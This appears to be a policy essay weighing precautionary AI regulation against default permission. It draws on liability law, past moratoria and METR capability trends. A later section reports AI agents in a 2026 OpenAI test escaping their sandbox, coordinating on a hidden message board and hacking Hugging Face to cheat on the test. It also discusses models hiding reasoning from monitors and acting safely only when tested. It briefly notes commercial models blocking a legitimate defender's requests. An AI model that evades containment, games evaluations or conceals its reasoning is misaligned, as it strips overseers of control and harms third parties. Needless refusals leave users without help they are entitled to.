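Seeking approval is a greater financial burden for small companies than for large ones. The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025) estimates that the legal fees for even updating a privacy policy can take about a tenth of a startup's monthly budget. If an application for approval cost $5 million, it would use half of a startup's $10 million budget but only 0.5% of a $1 billion training budget. An established company might therefore welcome an approval requirement even if it complains about it publicly.

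This is a good argument against licensing every AI product, but it is weaker when applied to AGI. The cost of computation already keeps nearly everyone from developing AGI, and a law can exempt small developers, as California's SB 53 mostly does.

The abuse of political power is a more serious concern. Officials choosing who may build the most capable AI could favour the government's allies. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push development into the military and make an AI-assisted coup more likely.

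However, default permission can also concentrate power, because AI companies could grow very large without any help from a licensing agency. Dean Ball, who co-wrote President Trump's AI Action Plan and is a prominent sceptic of AI regulation, thinks democratic governments are meant to be reactive. But in an interview with Robert Wiblin, he worried about dangerous imbalances of power if AI companies came to be worth $50 trillion.

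### Liability and existing law

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe Thierer's approach as enforcing existing laws and encouraging industry to regulate itself through "soft law", such as voluntary standards. The existing laws Thierer has in mind include injury claims, class actions, contract law, consumer protection and regulators' power to recall products. Sector law also applies, so a company that builds a language model into a medical device still needs whatever approval the device requires. Patients can therefore have precautionary protection even if the model's developer never asked anyone's permission.

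Liability usually takes one of two forms. Under negligence, the victim must show that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the product or activity caused the harm. Either way, a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it can choose the cheapest effective method. No official has to define "safe" in advance, which is an advantage when nobody knows how. But victims need to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face at first could not tell where its attackers came from.

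### Damages nobody could pay

Liability also gives developers too little incentive to prevent damage that could exceed everything they own. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, far more than it costs. But a developer with only $20 billion can lose no more than that, so the safeguard would save its shareholders an expected $20 million (0.1% of $20 billion), and they would be better off without it.

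Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, because it would provide more money for victims and give insurers their own reasons to inspect developers. The owners of American nuclear reactors must carry insurance and share the cost of a serious accident, but the law caps the total they pay, so victims or taxpayers would bear the rest.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages in smaller cases. If a type of failure causes 100 minor accidents for every trillion-dollar disaster, a court could charge the developer an extra $10 billion for each minor accident, while the developer can still pay. This would restore the missing incentive in the example above. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual harm, and $10 billion for a $10 million accident would be a thousand times the harm.

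Neither remedy works for a disaster that leaves no functioning courts. If the disaster would kill everyone, the threat of a lawsuit adds nothing to the developer's own wish to survive, because nobody would be left to sue. A court can sometimes forbid an activity beforehand, but whoever asks for the order generally has to show that harm is likely.

Some supporters of default permission reply that such disasters are too far-fetched to base laws on. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) argues that the severe harms described in the draft report resemble the familiar harms of the internet and social media, and that none is really catastrophic. Ball writes in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that he is sceptical of existential risk and opposes pauses and bans. But he told Wiblin that using AI in bioweapons research was obviously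 "a real threat model". An engineered pandemic could do far more damage than any AI company could pay for, even if it came nowhere near ending humanity.

### Exceptions for catastrophic risk

Thierer accepts precaution in some cases. He would reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life". He puts autonomous weapons in this class and says precaution is the right default for them.

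Whether AGI falls under Thierer's exception to permissionless innovation depends largely on the word "or". Taken literally, it means that a catastrophic harm qualifies even if it is not highly probable, so AGI might be an exception. If the harm must also be probable and immediate, AGI probably isn't one. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises the exception as a "concrete, near-term threat", which suggests the narrower reading.

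On the broader reading, Thierer could disagree with a moderate supporter of precaution only about the evidence. ITIF's preference for audits and incident monitoring is close to adaptive regulation, and a law that listed in advance which AI abilities end the default permission to develop would be anticipatory. The positions still differ when nobody can tell whether an exception applies, because Thierer wants critics to prove the risk and would let the developer continue in the meantime.

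### Liability for the model that trains its successor

The developer in the recurring example could start the run tomorrow, with engineers reading one summary a week, but it would still have some reason to be careful. If the successor later broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue and demand the training logs, and a court might well decide that relying on weekly summaries was negligent. An insurer that foresaw such a lawsuit might refuse to cover the run unless engineers reviewed more of the work.

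Defenders of default permission could add that having engineers run the training would take four months longer. About 21 million people, or 0.25% of the world's population, die in four months. This argument is strongest on the very generous assumption that the successor would be AGI and would end all deaths as soon as it was ready. Even then, the delay would save more of the people alive today than would die during it if human review reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. The real threshold would be much lower, since new treatments take years to test and distribute.

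Liability would work best if a flaw in the successor caused a small accident soon after release. If the damage came instead from another model that the successor had trained, the hospital's lawyers might have to trace the harm back through two training runs to a change that no engineer had read.

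## What precaution achieved and cost in other technologies

Lawsuits come after the damage, so it matters what happened when governments acted earlier. Supporters of precaution often cite asbestos, which governments banned decades too late, while critics cite nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops. Either side can keep adding examples, so it is best to start with researchers who chose their cases systematically.

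### Europe compared with the United States

The political scientist David Vogel argues that the United States and Europe switched places on precaution. *The Politics of Precaution* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) describes American rules as generally stricter from 1960 to 1990, and European rules as stricter afterwards.

*Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) tested both ideas. The researchers collected 403 published lists of risks, merged the duplicates, and removed entries that no regulator could act on, such as a friend not appreciating a gift. That left 2,878 risks, from which they drew 100 at random. For every year from 1970 to 2004, they scored each risk +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or the researchers could not tell.

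The average score was −0.02, or 0.04 when weighted by the researchers' confidence in each score. Neither differs significantly from zero. Scores shifted slightly towards European strictness after about 1990, as Vogel's view would predict, but the shift was no bigger than if three to six of the 100 risks had changed sides. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014) summarises a later book on the same question, which also found that both sides apply precaution selectively.

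Random sampling prevented the researchers from picking famous disputes, but it could not correct for the lists they sampled from, which came mostly from English-language academic work on how people perceive risk. Recording a tie whenever information was missing made the two sides look more alike, and for 12 of the 100 risks the researchers found no rules. They compared the rules as written, without checking enforcement. They also weighted every risk equally, so a danger to all of humanity would have made up one hundredth of the score.

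The study weakens one popular argument against precaution, that it is to blame for Europe's smaller technology industry. That argument holds only if Europe was more precautionary in general, and for health, safety and the environment it apparently was not, at least until 2004. The study does not show whether strict rules did any good.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, contained only cases in which governments had ignored a warning that proved right. Its editors had asked industry for cases of needless precaution but received none that they considered suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched for such cases and found 88 that someone had described as an overreaction, most of them in four works.

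They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists later had "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist.

| How Hansen and Tickner classified the case | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still inconclusive | 32 | GM organisms |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
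| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Food irradiation |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that the fear of them is misplaced. Their method doesn't support the first conclusion. They examined complaints about precaution, not a sample of precautionary measures, so 4 out of 88 is mostly evidence that the critics' lists were unreliable, not an error rate for precaution.

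Their definition also counts doubtful cases in favour of precaution. Of the 32 cases classed as either real risks or false alarms, 4 (12.5%) were false alarms. If half of the inconclusive cases turned out to be false alarms and the other half real risks, the figure would be 20 out of 64 (31%). Mobile phones were among the inconclusive cases, and a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between them and brain cancer.

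The count omits two drawbacks of precaution. Regulators can respond too strongly to a real risk. Hansen and Tickner classify acid rain as real because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests, but that classification doesn't show how much it was worth spending to prevent acid rain. A precaution can also create a new danger, which was Sunstein's main objection.

Regulators may also have raised few false alarms because they usually needed good evidence before they could act, as Hansen and Tickner suggest. A government that acted on weaker evidence would catch more real dangers but also raise more false alarms, so the low count is weak evidence that a much stricter rule for AI would raise few.

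Regulators held back a new technology in only one of the four false alarms. American officials approved no further uses of food irradiation from the late 1960s until the 1980s, though it kills bacteria that cause food poisoning. That case is hard to reconcile with the authors' claim that regulators can quickly notice when they have gone too far.

The deadliest false alarm was the US swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976. The government vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and suspended the programme after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disorder, six of them fatal. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Officials feared that distribution would then take too long, but the suggestion shows that precaution can mean preparing a drastic measure without using it yet.

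### Japan after Fukushima

Nuclear power supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity until March 2011, when a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The government gradually shut down the country's other reactors, including those in places with little risk of earthquakes, and by May 2012 none was running. To avoid blackouts, it urged people to save electricity, especially on air conditioning. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) estimates that these campaigns could have led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year.

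Regions that had relied more on nuclear power generally had higher targets for saving electricity. In 2011, the target for the Tokyo region was 15%, while Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, had no target. When He and Tanaka compared how deaths changed with temperature in each region, they found that extreme temperatures killed more people where the targets were higher. In the Tokyo and Tohoku areas, the average air conditioner setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer.

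*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, examines the rise in electricity prices after Japan shut down its nuclear plants following the Fukushima accident. It estimates that higher prices probably caused more deaths within four years than the accident did. Its toll for the accident combines a projected 130 deaths from radiation with an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation, which was also a precaution. He and Tanaka note that Neidell and colleagues found more deaths in winter but not in summer, and that prices explain only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use, so the two studies mostly measure different effects.

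On these figures, the energy-saving campaigns caused as many deaths every year as five or six accidents like Fukushima. This is strong evidence that the shutdown did more harm than good, though it has limits. The estimate would be wrong if something else had made heat deadlier in the regions that used to rely on nuclear power. A meltdown closer to Tokyo could have been far worse than Fukushima. The government could also have responded to the shortage differently, for instance by telling elderly people to keep their air conditioning on.

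Japan's shutdown took away something people already depended on. A pause in training new AI models would leave existing models in use, so people would lose the benefits that new models would have brought, which are much harder to count. A law that prohibited models already in use, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might, would be more like the shutdown.

### Asbestos

The European Environment Agency dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears decades after exposure, and it still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain.

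According to a Dutch estimate, banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims and €19 billion in clean-up and compensation. The link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven in 1965, so this is a fair example of the harm that waiting for proof can cause. But the example was chosen with hindsight. Officials in 1965 could not know which of the substances under suspicion would prove so deadly, and the estimate leaves out the cost of banning the others too.

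The long delay between exposure and illness made the mistake worse. By the time doctors could count the deaths, builders had put asbestos into homes and schools, and millions of people had inhaled it.

### Four moratoria

The closest precedents for an AI pause come from biology. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, for example by making a virus more contagious. Heritable genome editing makes changes to the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm that the resulting child can pass on.

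| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | New GM products in the EU, 1998–2004 | Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Heritable genome editing, since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fear that bacteria with foreign genes could spread disease | Public opposition and doubts about safety | Experiments with bird flu, then accidents in US government laboratories | New tools that made it practical to edit embryos |
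| Scope | Two types of experiment | All new approvals | US federal funding for work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
| Exit condition | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Rules on labelling and tracing | A new federal policy | Resolved safety questions and broad social consensus |
| Compliance | Universal | Complete | Officials stopped 21 projects, then exempted ten | One known breach |
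| Result | Research resumed under rules that officials later relaxed | Imports resumed, but Europe grows few GM crops | Extra review of risky projects, and a second pause in 2025 | Still in force in most countries |

By 1973, biologists could join DNA from different species and copy it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One could make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and the other could spread DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The signatories admitted that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

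At that meeting, held in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, about 150 scientists agreed that the research could resume under strict rules. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, the highest of which required airlocks and protective clothing. For some experiments, scientists also had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Officials could amend the rules as they learned more, and within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

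Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. If the experiments were never dangerous, the moratorium prevented no harm, although people often cite it as a triumph of precaution. The guidelines might even count as a false alarm under Hansen and Tickner's definition, though they are not among the 88 cases. The better defence of the moratorium is that it delayed only a few experiments by several months, and in return scientists gained public trust and, as Berg points out, avoided restrictive laws.

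Europe's halt on GM products was much less orderly. The EU approved its last new GM foods before the halt in April 1998. In June 1999, France and Greece led a call to stop approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing. GMWatch's *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004), a chronology from a group that campaigns against GM food, lists the five governments that joined them. These governments together could block any approval.

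The EU never formally adopted the halt, and denied before the World Trade Organization (WTO) that it existed. A WTO panel found that the halt was real and had caused undue delays (WTO 2006). According to IISD, a Canadian research institute, the delays affected 24 products, and the panel also found that national bans on products the EU had already approved lacked sufficient scientific evidence. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* reports that American industry groups put the cost to US exporters at about $300 million a year, though these groups had an interest in a high figure.

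The labelling rules took effect in April 2004, and approvals resumed soon afterwards with a type of sweetcorn. CORDIS's *Commission give the green light to GM crop* notes that companies could import it but not grow it in Europe. The rules met the governments' stated condition, but the public opposition behind it continued. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban GM cultivation without showing that a crop is unsafe.

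The American pause on gain-of-function research depended on officials deciding which experiments were dangerous. In 2016, the NIH decided that a grant for bat coronavirus research, some of it in Wuhan, was outside the pause, and critics still dispute that decision. The pause also covered only research funded by the US government. It ended in December 2017 with a new review procedure. In May 2025, President Trump again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, pending another policy.

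Many countries already prohibited heritable genome editing when scientists at an international summit called for restraint in 2015. In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a third child was born later. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, but none stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China has since made the practice a specific crime. One breach in more than a decade is a fairly good record, although the three children will live with the consequences.

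### Whether AGI development meets the same conditions

Four cases are too few to prove what makes a moratorium work. Still, the recombinant DNA moratorium had several advantages, and AGI development shares only some of them.

Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and some of the leading researchers had signed the letter calling for a pause. Few companies can afford the largest AI training runs today, but they are close rivals, some in countries that distrust each other. An AI company that paused alone could lose its position in the market, which is a bigger loss than the discovery a biologist might have lost to a colleague by waiting until Asilomar.

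Berg doubts that a meeting like Asilomar would succeed where people have strong economic interests or irreconcilable values. Recombinant DNA had already attracted some commercial interest by then, since Stanford University applied for a patent in November 1974, during the moratorium. But the first big company in the field, Genentech, was not founded until 1976, whereas AI companies already have products, investors and lobbyists.

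The US government controlled most of the money for recombinant DNA research, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. The government used the same power to pause gain-of-function research. Leading AI companies rely on private investment, so a government would need a law or control over the chip supply to restrain them.

A halt is also more likely to hold when breaches are easy to see. Europe's halt held completely because nobody can grant an official approval in secret. Biologists normally publish their work, so a secret experiment would have brought them little credit. He Jiankui, by contrast, kept his work from the public until the twins had been born. A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders cannot easily tell what its computers are doing, and a company can profit from a better training method without publishing it. If the developer in the recurring example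 let its model train a successor, the data centre would look much the same from outside as if engineers were doing the training.

Of these conditions, a clear way to end the moratorium may be the one that people proposing an AI moratorium can influence most. The biologists asked for a meeting within months and had a specific technical problem to solve, which was how to keep bacteria in the laboratory. The 2015 statement on genome editing instead required that safety questions be resolved and that there be broad social consensus, with no date and no agreed way to measure either. More than ten years later, neither condition has been met to general satisfaction. The 2025 statement on superintelligence sets nearly the same two conditions, so the prohibition it calls for could easily become permanent in practice.

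Narrow moratoria also left people free to do related work. Restraint on heritable gene editing did not stop scientists from editing patients' cells, and in 2023 regulators approved the first such treatment based on CRISPR, for sickle cell disease. A narrow AI moratorium might cover only training runs in which a model trains its successor without close human review. It could end once independent evaluators had shown that reviewers reliably catch planted flaws. Meanwhile, the developer could have its own engineers train the successor and lose only a few months. This would delay developers much less than stopping all large training runs, but it would not address dangers that arise when people direct the training.

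### Where the comparison breaks down

All these precedents involve harm that humanity could survive. As Taleb and colleagues warned, evidence of ruin would come too late to use. Even a long list of false alarms or ignored warnings would therefore not show whether AGI is dangerous.

A moratorium on GM crops could also have an effect within one region. European governments kept the crops out of European fields even though farmers elsewhere were planting about 80 million hectares of them by 2004. But a country that stopped developing AGI would still be exposed to AGI built elsewhere, so its halt might remove little of the risk.

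Biologists could also learn about the hazards by experimenting under containment. When they test whether a weakened bacterium can survive outside the laboratory, the bacterium cannot recognise the test, but an AI model might recognise that it is being tested and behave safely only then. Researchers could therefore run as many experiments during an AI moratorium as the biologists did and still know less about whether it was safe to resume.

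## Whether warnings would come in time to correct mistakes

Adaptive regulation works when people notice mistakes, survive them, and correct them faster than the danger grows. Supporters of strong precaution think at least one of these conditions fails for AGI. Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee the others, since people could notice a failure immediately and still be unable to undo it.

### Waiting for evidence

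The *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI can improve suddenly, so officials often have to decide before much research exists. Early measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but if officials wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to reduce the risk. Collingridge's warning was milder, because he expected late correction to be slow and expensive but still possible.

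Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence affects which dangers officials hear about. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers find it easier to study harms that are familiar and measurable. Officials who insist on strong evidence will therefore tend to neglect unprecedented harms. Industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

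Casper and his co-authors want governments to start with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 goals, including outside risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Even a supporter of default permission could accept many of these, because a duty to report doesn't stop anyone from building anything. But such rules resolve the dilemma only if informative failures happen before the catastrophic one and somebody notices them.

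### Who noticed the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board and 700 joined the attack.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The exchange on 16 July comes from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

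| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | Security staff who did not know the significance of this responded to an outage the agents had caused; their repairs wiped the message board, and testing resumed |
| 8 July | Agents were back on the internet with a new message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
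| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible; OpenAI asked whether it was affected |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

The victim therefore detected the attack before the developer did. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, which is about right counting from 8 July, but it took nearly eight weeks counting from late May. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the July alert, but the company did not disclose the signs it missed in May until its August account.

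The delay had fairly ordinary causes. One team did not pass on what it knew, and OpenAI was not running its monitors of the agents' written reasoning on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, so the monitors may be worse at catching a different kind of failure.

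People can also notice an incident and disagree about what it means. OpenAI called the Hugging Face hack a "warning shot". In *What OpenAI's rogue agent really did in the Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says the agent had not gone rogue, because it was given a task and cheated to complete it. Both descriptions could be correct. Agents seeking only test answers have little reason to cause wider damage, but people had still lost control of these agents.

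### What companies and regulators changed

OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also extended its monitoring and clarified who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These changes are substantial, but OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra eight days after describing them. Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

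Governments were slower to respond. At a hearing on 10 August, a California official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. If an attack by 700 agents on another company falls below it, the state will learn about few incidents through its reporting rule. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, three state lawmakers asked AI companies to form a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

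Europe's rules worked somewhat better. OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the incident, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) says that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

What the US government did is less clear. In October, AiSeek reported in *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) that the administration had made incident reporting mandatory, without specifying penalties. Seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies still decide how, when and what to report. If the rule is as strict as AiSeek described, it had apparently not changed companies' practices much by then.

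These gaps matter especially for adaptive regulation, because incidents can inform policy only if officials find out about them. LawAI argues that real incidents can settle disagreements about both facts and policy, and can prepare governments for later incidents.

### How much AI changes between reviews

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

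If the horizon doubles every d months, then over T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

With d = 3.6, the horizon doubles 12 / 3.6 ≈ 3.3 times a year, a tenfold increase. Over three years it doubles ten times, growing by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon would be about 270 hours after one year, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and about 27,600 hours after three years, or close to 14 years of full-time work.

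The table compares this with two slower rates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which appeared in January.

| Time between reviews | Doubling every 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | Doubling every 131 days (trend since 2023, estimated in January 2026) | Doubling every 196 days (longer trend, estimated in January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
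| One year | 10 times | 7 times | 3.6 times |
| Three years | 1,000 times | 330 times | 48 times |

Even the slowest of these rates would be a problem for a law with a three-year review. The EU's first yearly review of the AI Act used incidents that were at least a year old, so on the November trend its evidence came from models with a tenth of the current horizon. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* notes that Bengio's group adjusted its own schedule, following its January 2025 report with an interim update that October and arguing that the field was advancing far too fast.

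### What task length measures

A 27-hour horizon means that a model fails half the time on tasks that take people 27 hours, so it does not show that the model can work reliably for that long. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and progress is slower where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

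Models also do worse on work inside companies than METR's benchmark trend suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the trend puts the length of tasks models can complete 80% of the time at 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, or five doublings, performance on real work would lag the benchmark by 18 months but improve just as fast. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which is a better reason to doubt the forecast than the gap itself.

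The measured rate seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the trend is so fast that this would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

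Inferring danger from task length is much harder. Gregory Lewis's essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't measure how many times better one is than another. A thousandfold longer horizon therefore doesn't mean a thousandfold greater risk. The risk might barely change for a year and then jump when models become able to hide from their monitors.

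The trend could also slow down. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted in early 2026 that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and that share cannot keep growing at the same rate. The November estimate shows no slowdown yet. The trend could get steeper if AI speeds up AI research, as METR thinks is happening at Anthropic.

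Models become harder to measure as they improve. Evaluators need nearly seven working weeks to time one person on a 270-hour task, and they have to time many people on many tasks. If the trend continues, regulators will have less evidence about each generation of models when they have to decide.

### Stopping an incident and changing a rule

A yearly review is only one way to correct a mistake. Somebody first has to stop the incident, which may take minutes or hours, and changing the rules comes later.

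The July incident was demanding on both counts. In Willison's timeline, the agents gained administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers in under 13 hours. The engineers in the recurring example, who read a weekly summary of what their model is doing, would usually learn of an intrusion that fast only after it was over. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is much better suited to intrusions of this speed. But even a fast response can run into unexpected obstacles. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used a downloadable model instead.

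Changing the rules takes longer because people first have to work out what went wrong. METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Six months after the first signs at OpenAI, at the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves what to report. If METR's trend held over that period, the models' horizon more than tripled. OpenAI rewrote its procedures within about six weeks of the July alert, and on that trend the horizon would have grown by less than a third in that time. Companies can evidently keep up with the models better than legislatures can, but they can also drop a new procedure when it becomes inconvenient.

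### Irving's argument that the answers will come too late

Fast correction is useless if the first serious mistake is fatal. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute and now works at Resolution, a research nonprofit. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he doesn't claim precision. The figure reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he thinks nobody can expect to settle until it is too late to change course, and he wants a pause in development now.

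Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) lists the four skills that Irving thinks an AI system would need: hacking, persuading people, concealing its thoughts, and coordinating many agents. He considers these very close to the abilities that companies deliberately train for. The agents in the July incident showed two of them, hacking and coordination. Concealment matters most to this dispute because OpenAI's main improvement was to monitor what its agents write as they reason, and a model that hides its reasoning would defeat that monitoring. Irving says concealment is increasingly common in the most capable models.

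He also told the podcast host Tom Reed that he expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. If he is right, years of success in controlling weaker models would be poor evidence that stronger ones can be controlled, much as a model's behaviour in tests it recognises as tests is poor evidence of its behaviour in use.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) uses the board game Go to illustrate how quick the shift might be. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. A regulator that reviewed progress once a year could have missed the whole transition. But Go has fixed rules and an automatic score, which help AI improve quickly, and METR's results suggest that judgement is harder to train.

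People might also see the danger and be unable to act. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports the alignment researcher's view that if China stole a laboratory's most advanced model, the laboratory could no longer slow down, even if it saw its own models going out of control.

### The view that loss of control would be gradual

Other researchers expect more time to correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly and are cautious about risky uses. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, but less reassuring about AI companies, which use their models internally long before anyone else does. The July incident began inside an AI company.

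A different argument is that AI will not improve itself very quickly. *Monday AI Radar 18* describes the researcher Nathan Lambert's case for "lossy self-improvement", in which friction at each step prevents a runaway process. The newsletter still predicts rapid self-improvement, but calls this the most persuasive argument against it.

Gradual loss of control may not be visible, though, because with accumulative risk no single harm looks like an emergency. Adaptive regulation would work only if loss of control were slow and people recognised it and were willing to act.

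### Evidence that would favour each side

Repeated incidents would support the gradual view if developers caught each one sooner than the last and then stopped that type of failure by changing a rule. The support would be stronger if developers found the problems before the victims did. Irving's view would gain support if people discovered serious failures only months after they happened, or if models learned to avoid a new monitor soon after developers introduced it.

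Some of these observations would be stronger evidence than others. Contained incidents will be weak evidence for anyone who expects them whether loss of control would be sudden or gradual. To illustrate with invented numbers, someone who thinks the two are equally likely might give a run of ten contained incidents a 90% chance on the gradual view and 60% on the sudden view, since weak models fail in survivable ways on both. That run should lower their probability of sudden loss of control only from 50% to 40%. A serious failure that stayed hidden for months might have a 20% chance on the gradual view and 60% on the sudden one, so it should raise the probability from 50% to 75%.

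The record of 2026 is mixed. People contained the July incident and OpenAI learned from it, but OpenAI missed the early signs, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts only after OpenAI's became public. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites a count of tens of thousands of incidents across the leading laboratories. The count could be high because agents are getting harder to control or because companies have started looking properly. A better test is whether these failures become rarer and shorter under the new rules. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent such failures.

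In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) objects to waiting for another warning shot. One of the outside investigators of the July attack writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it "might be the last one we get". Nobody can know that, but a regulator who waits for decisive evidence is betting on another survivable warning.

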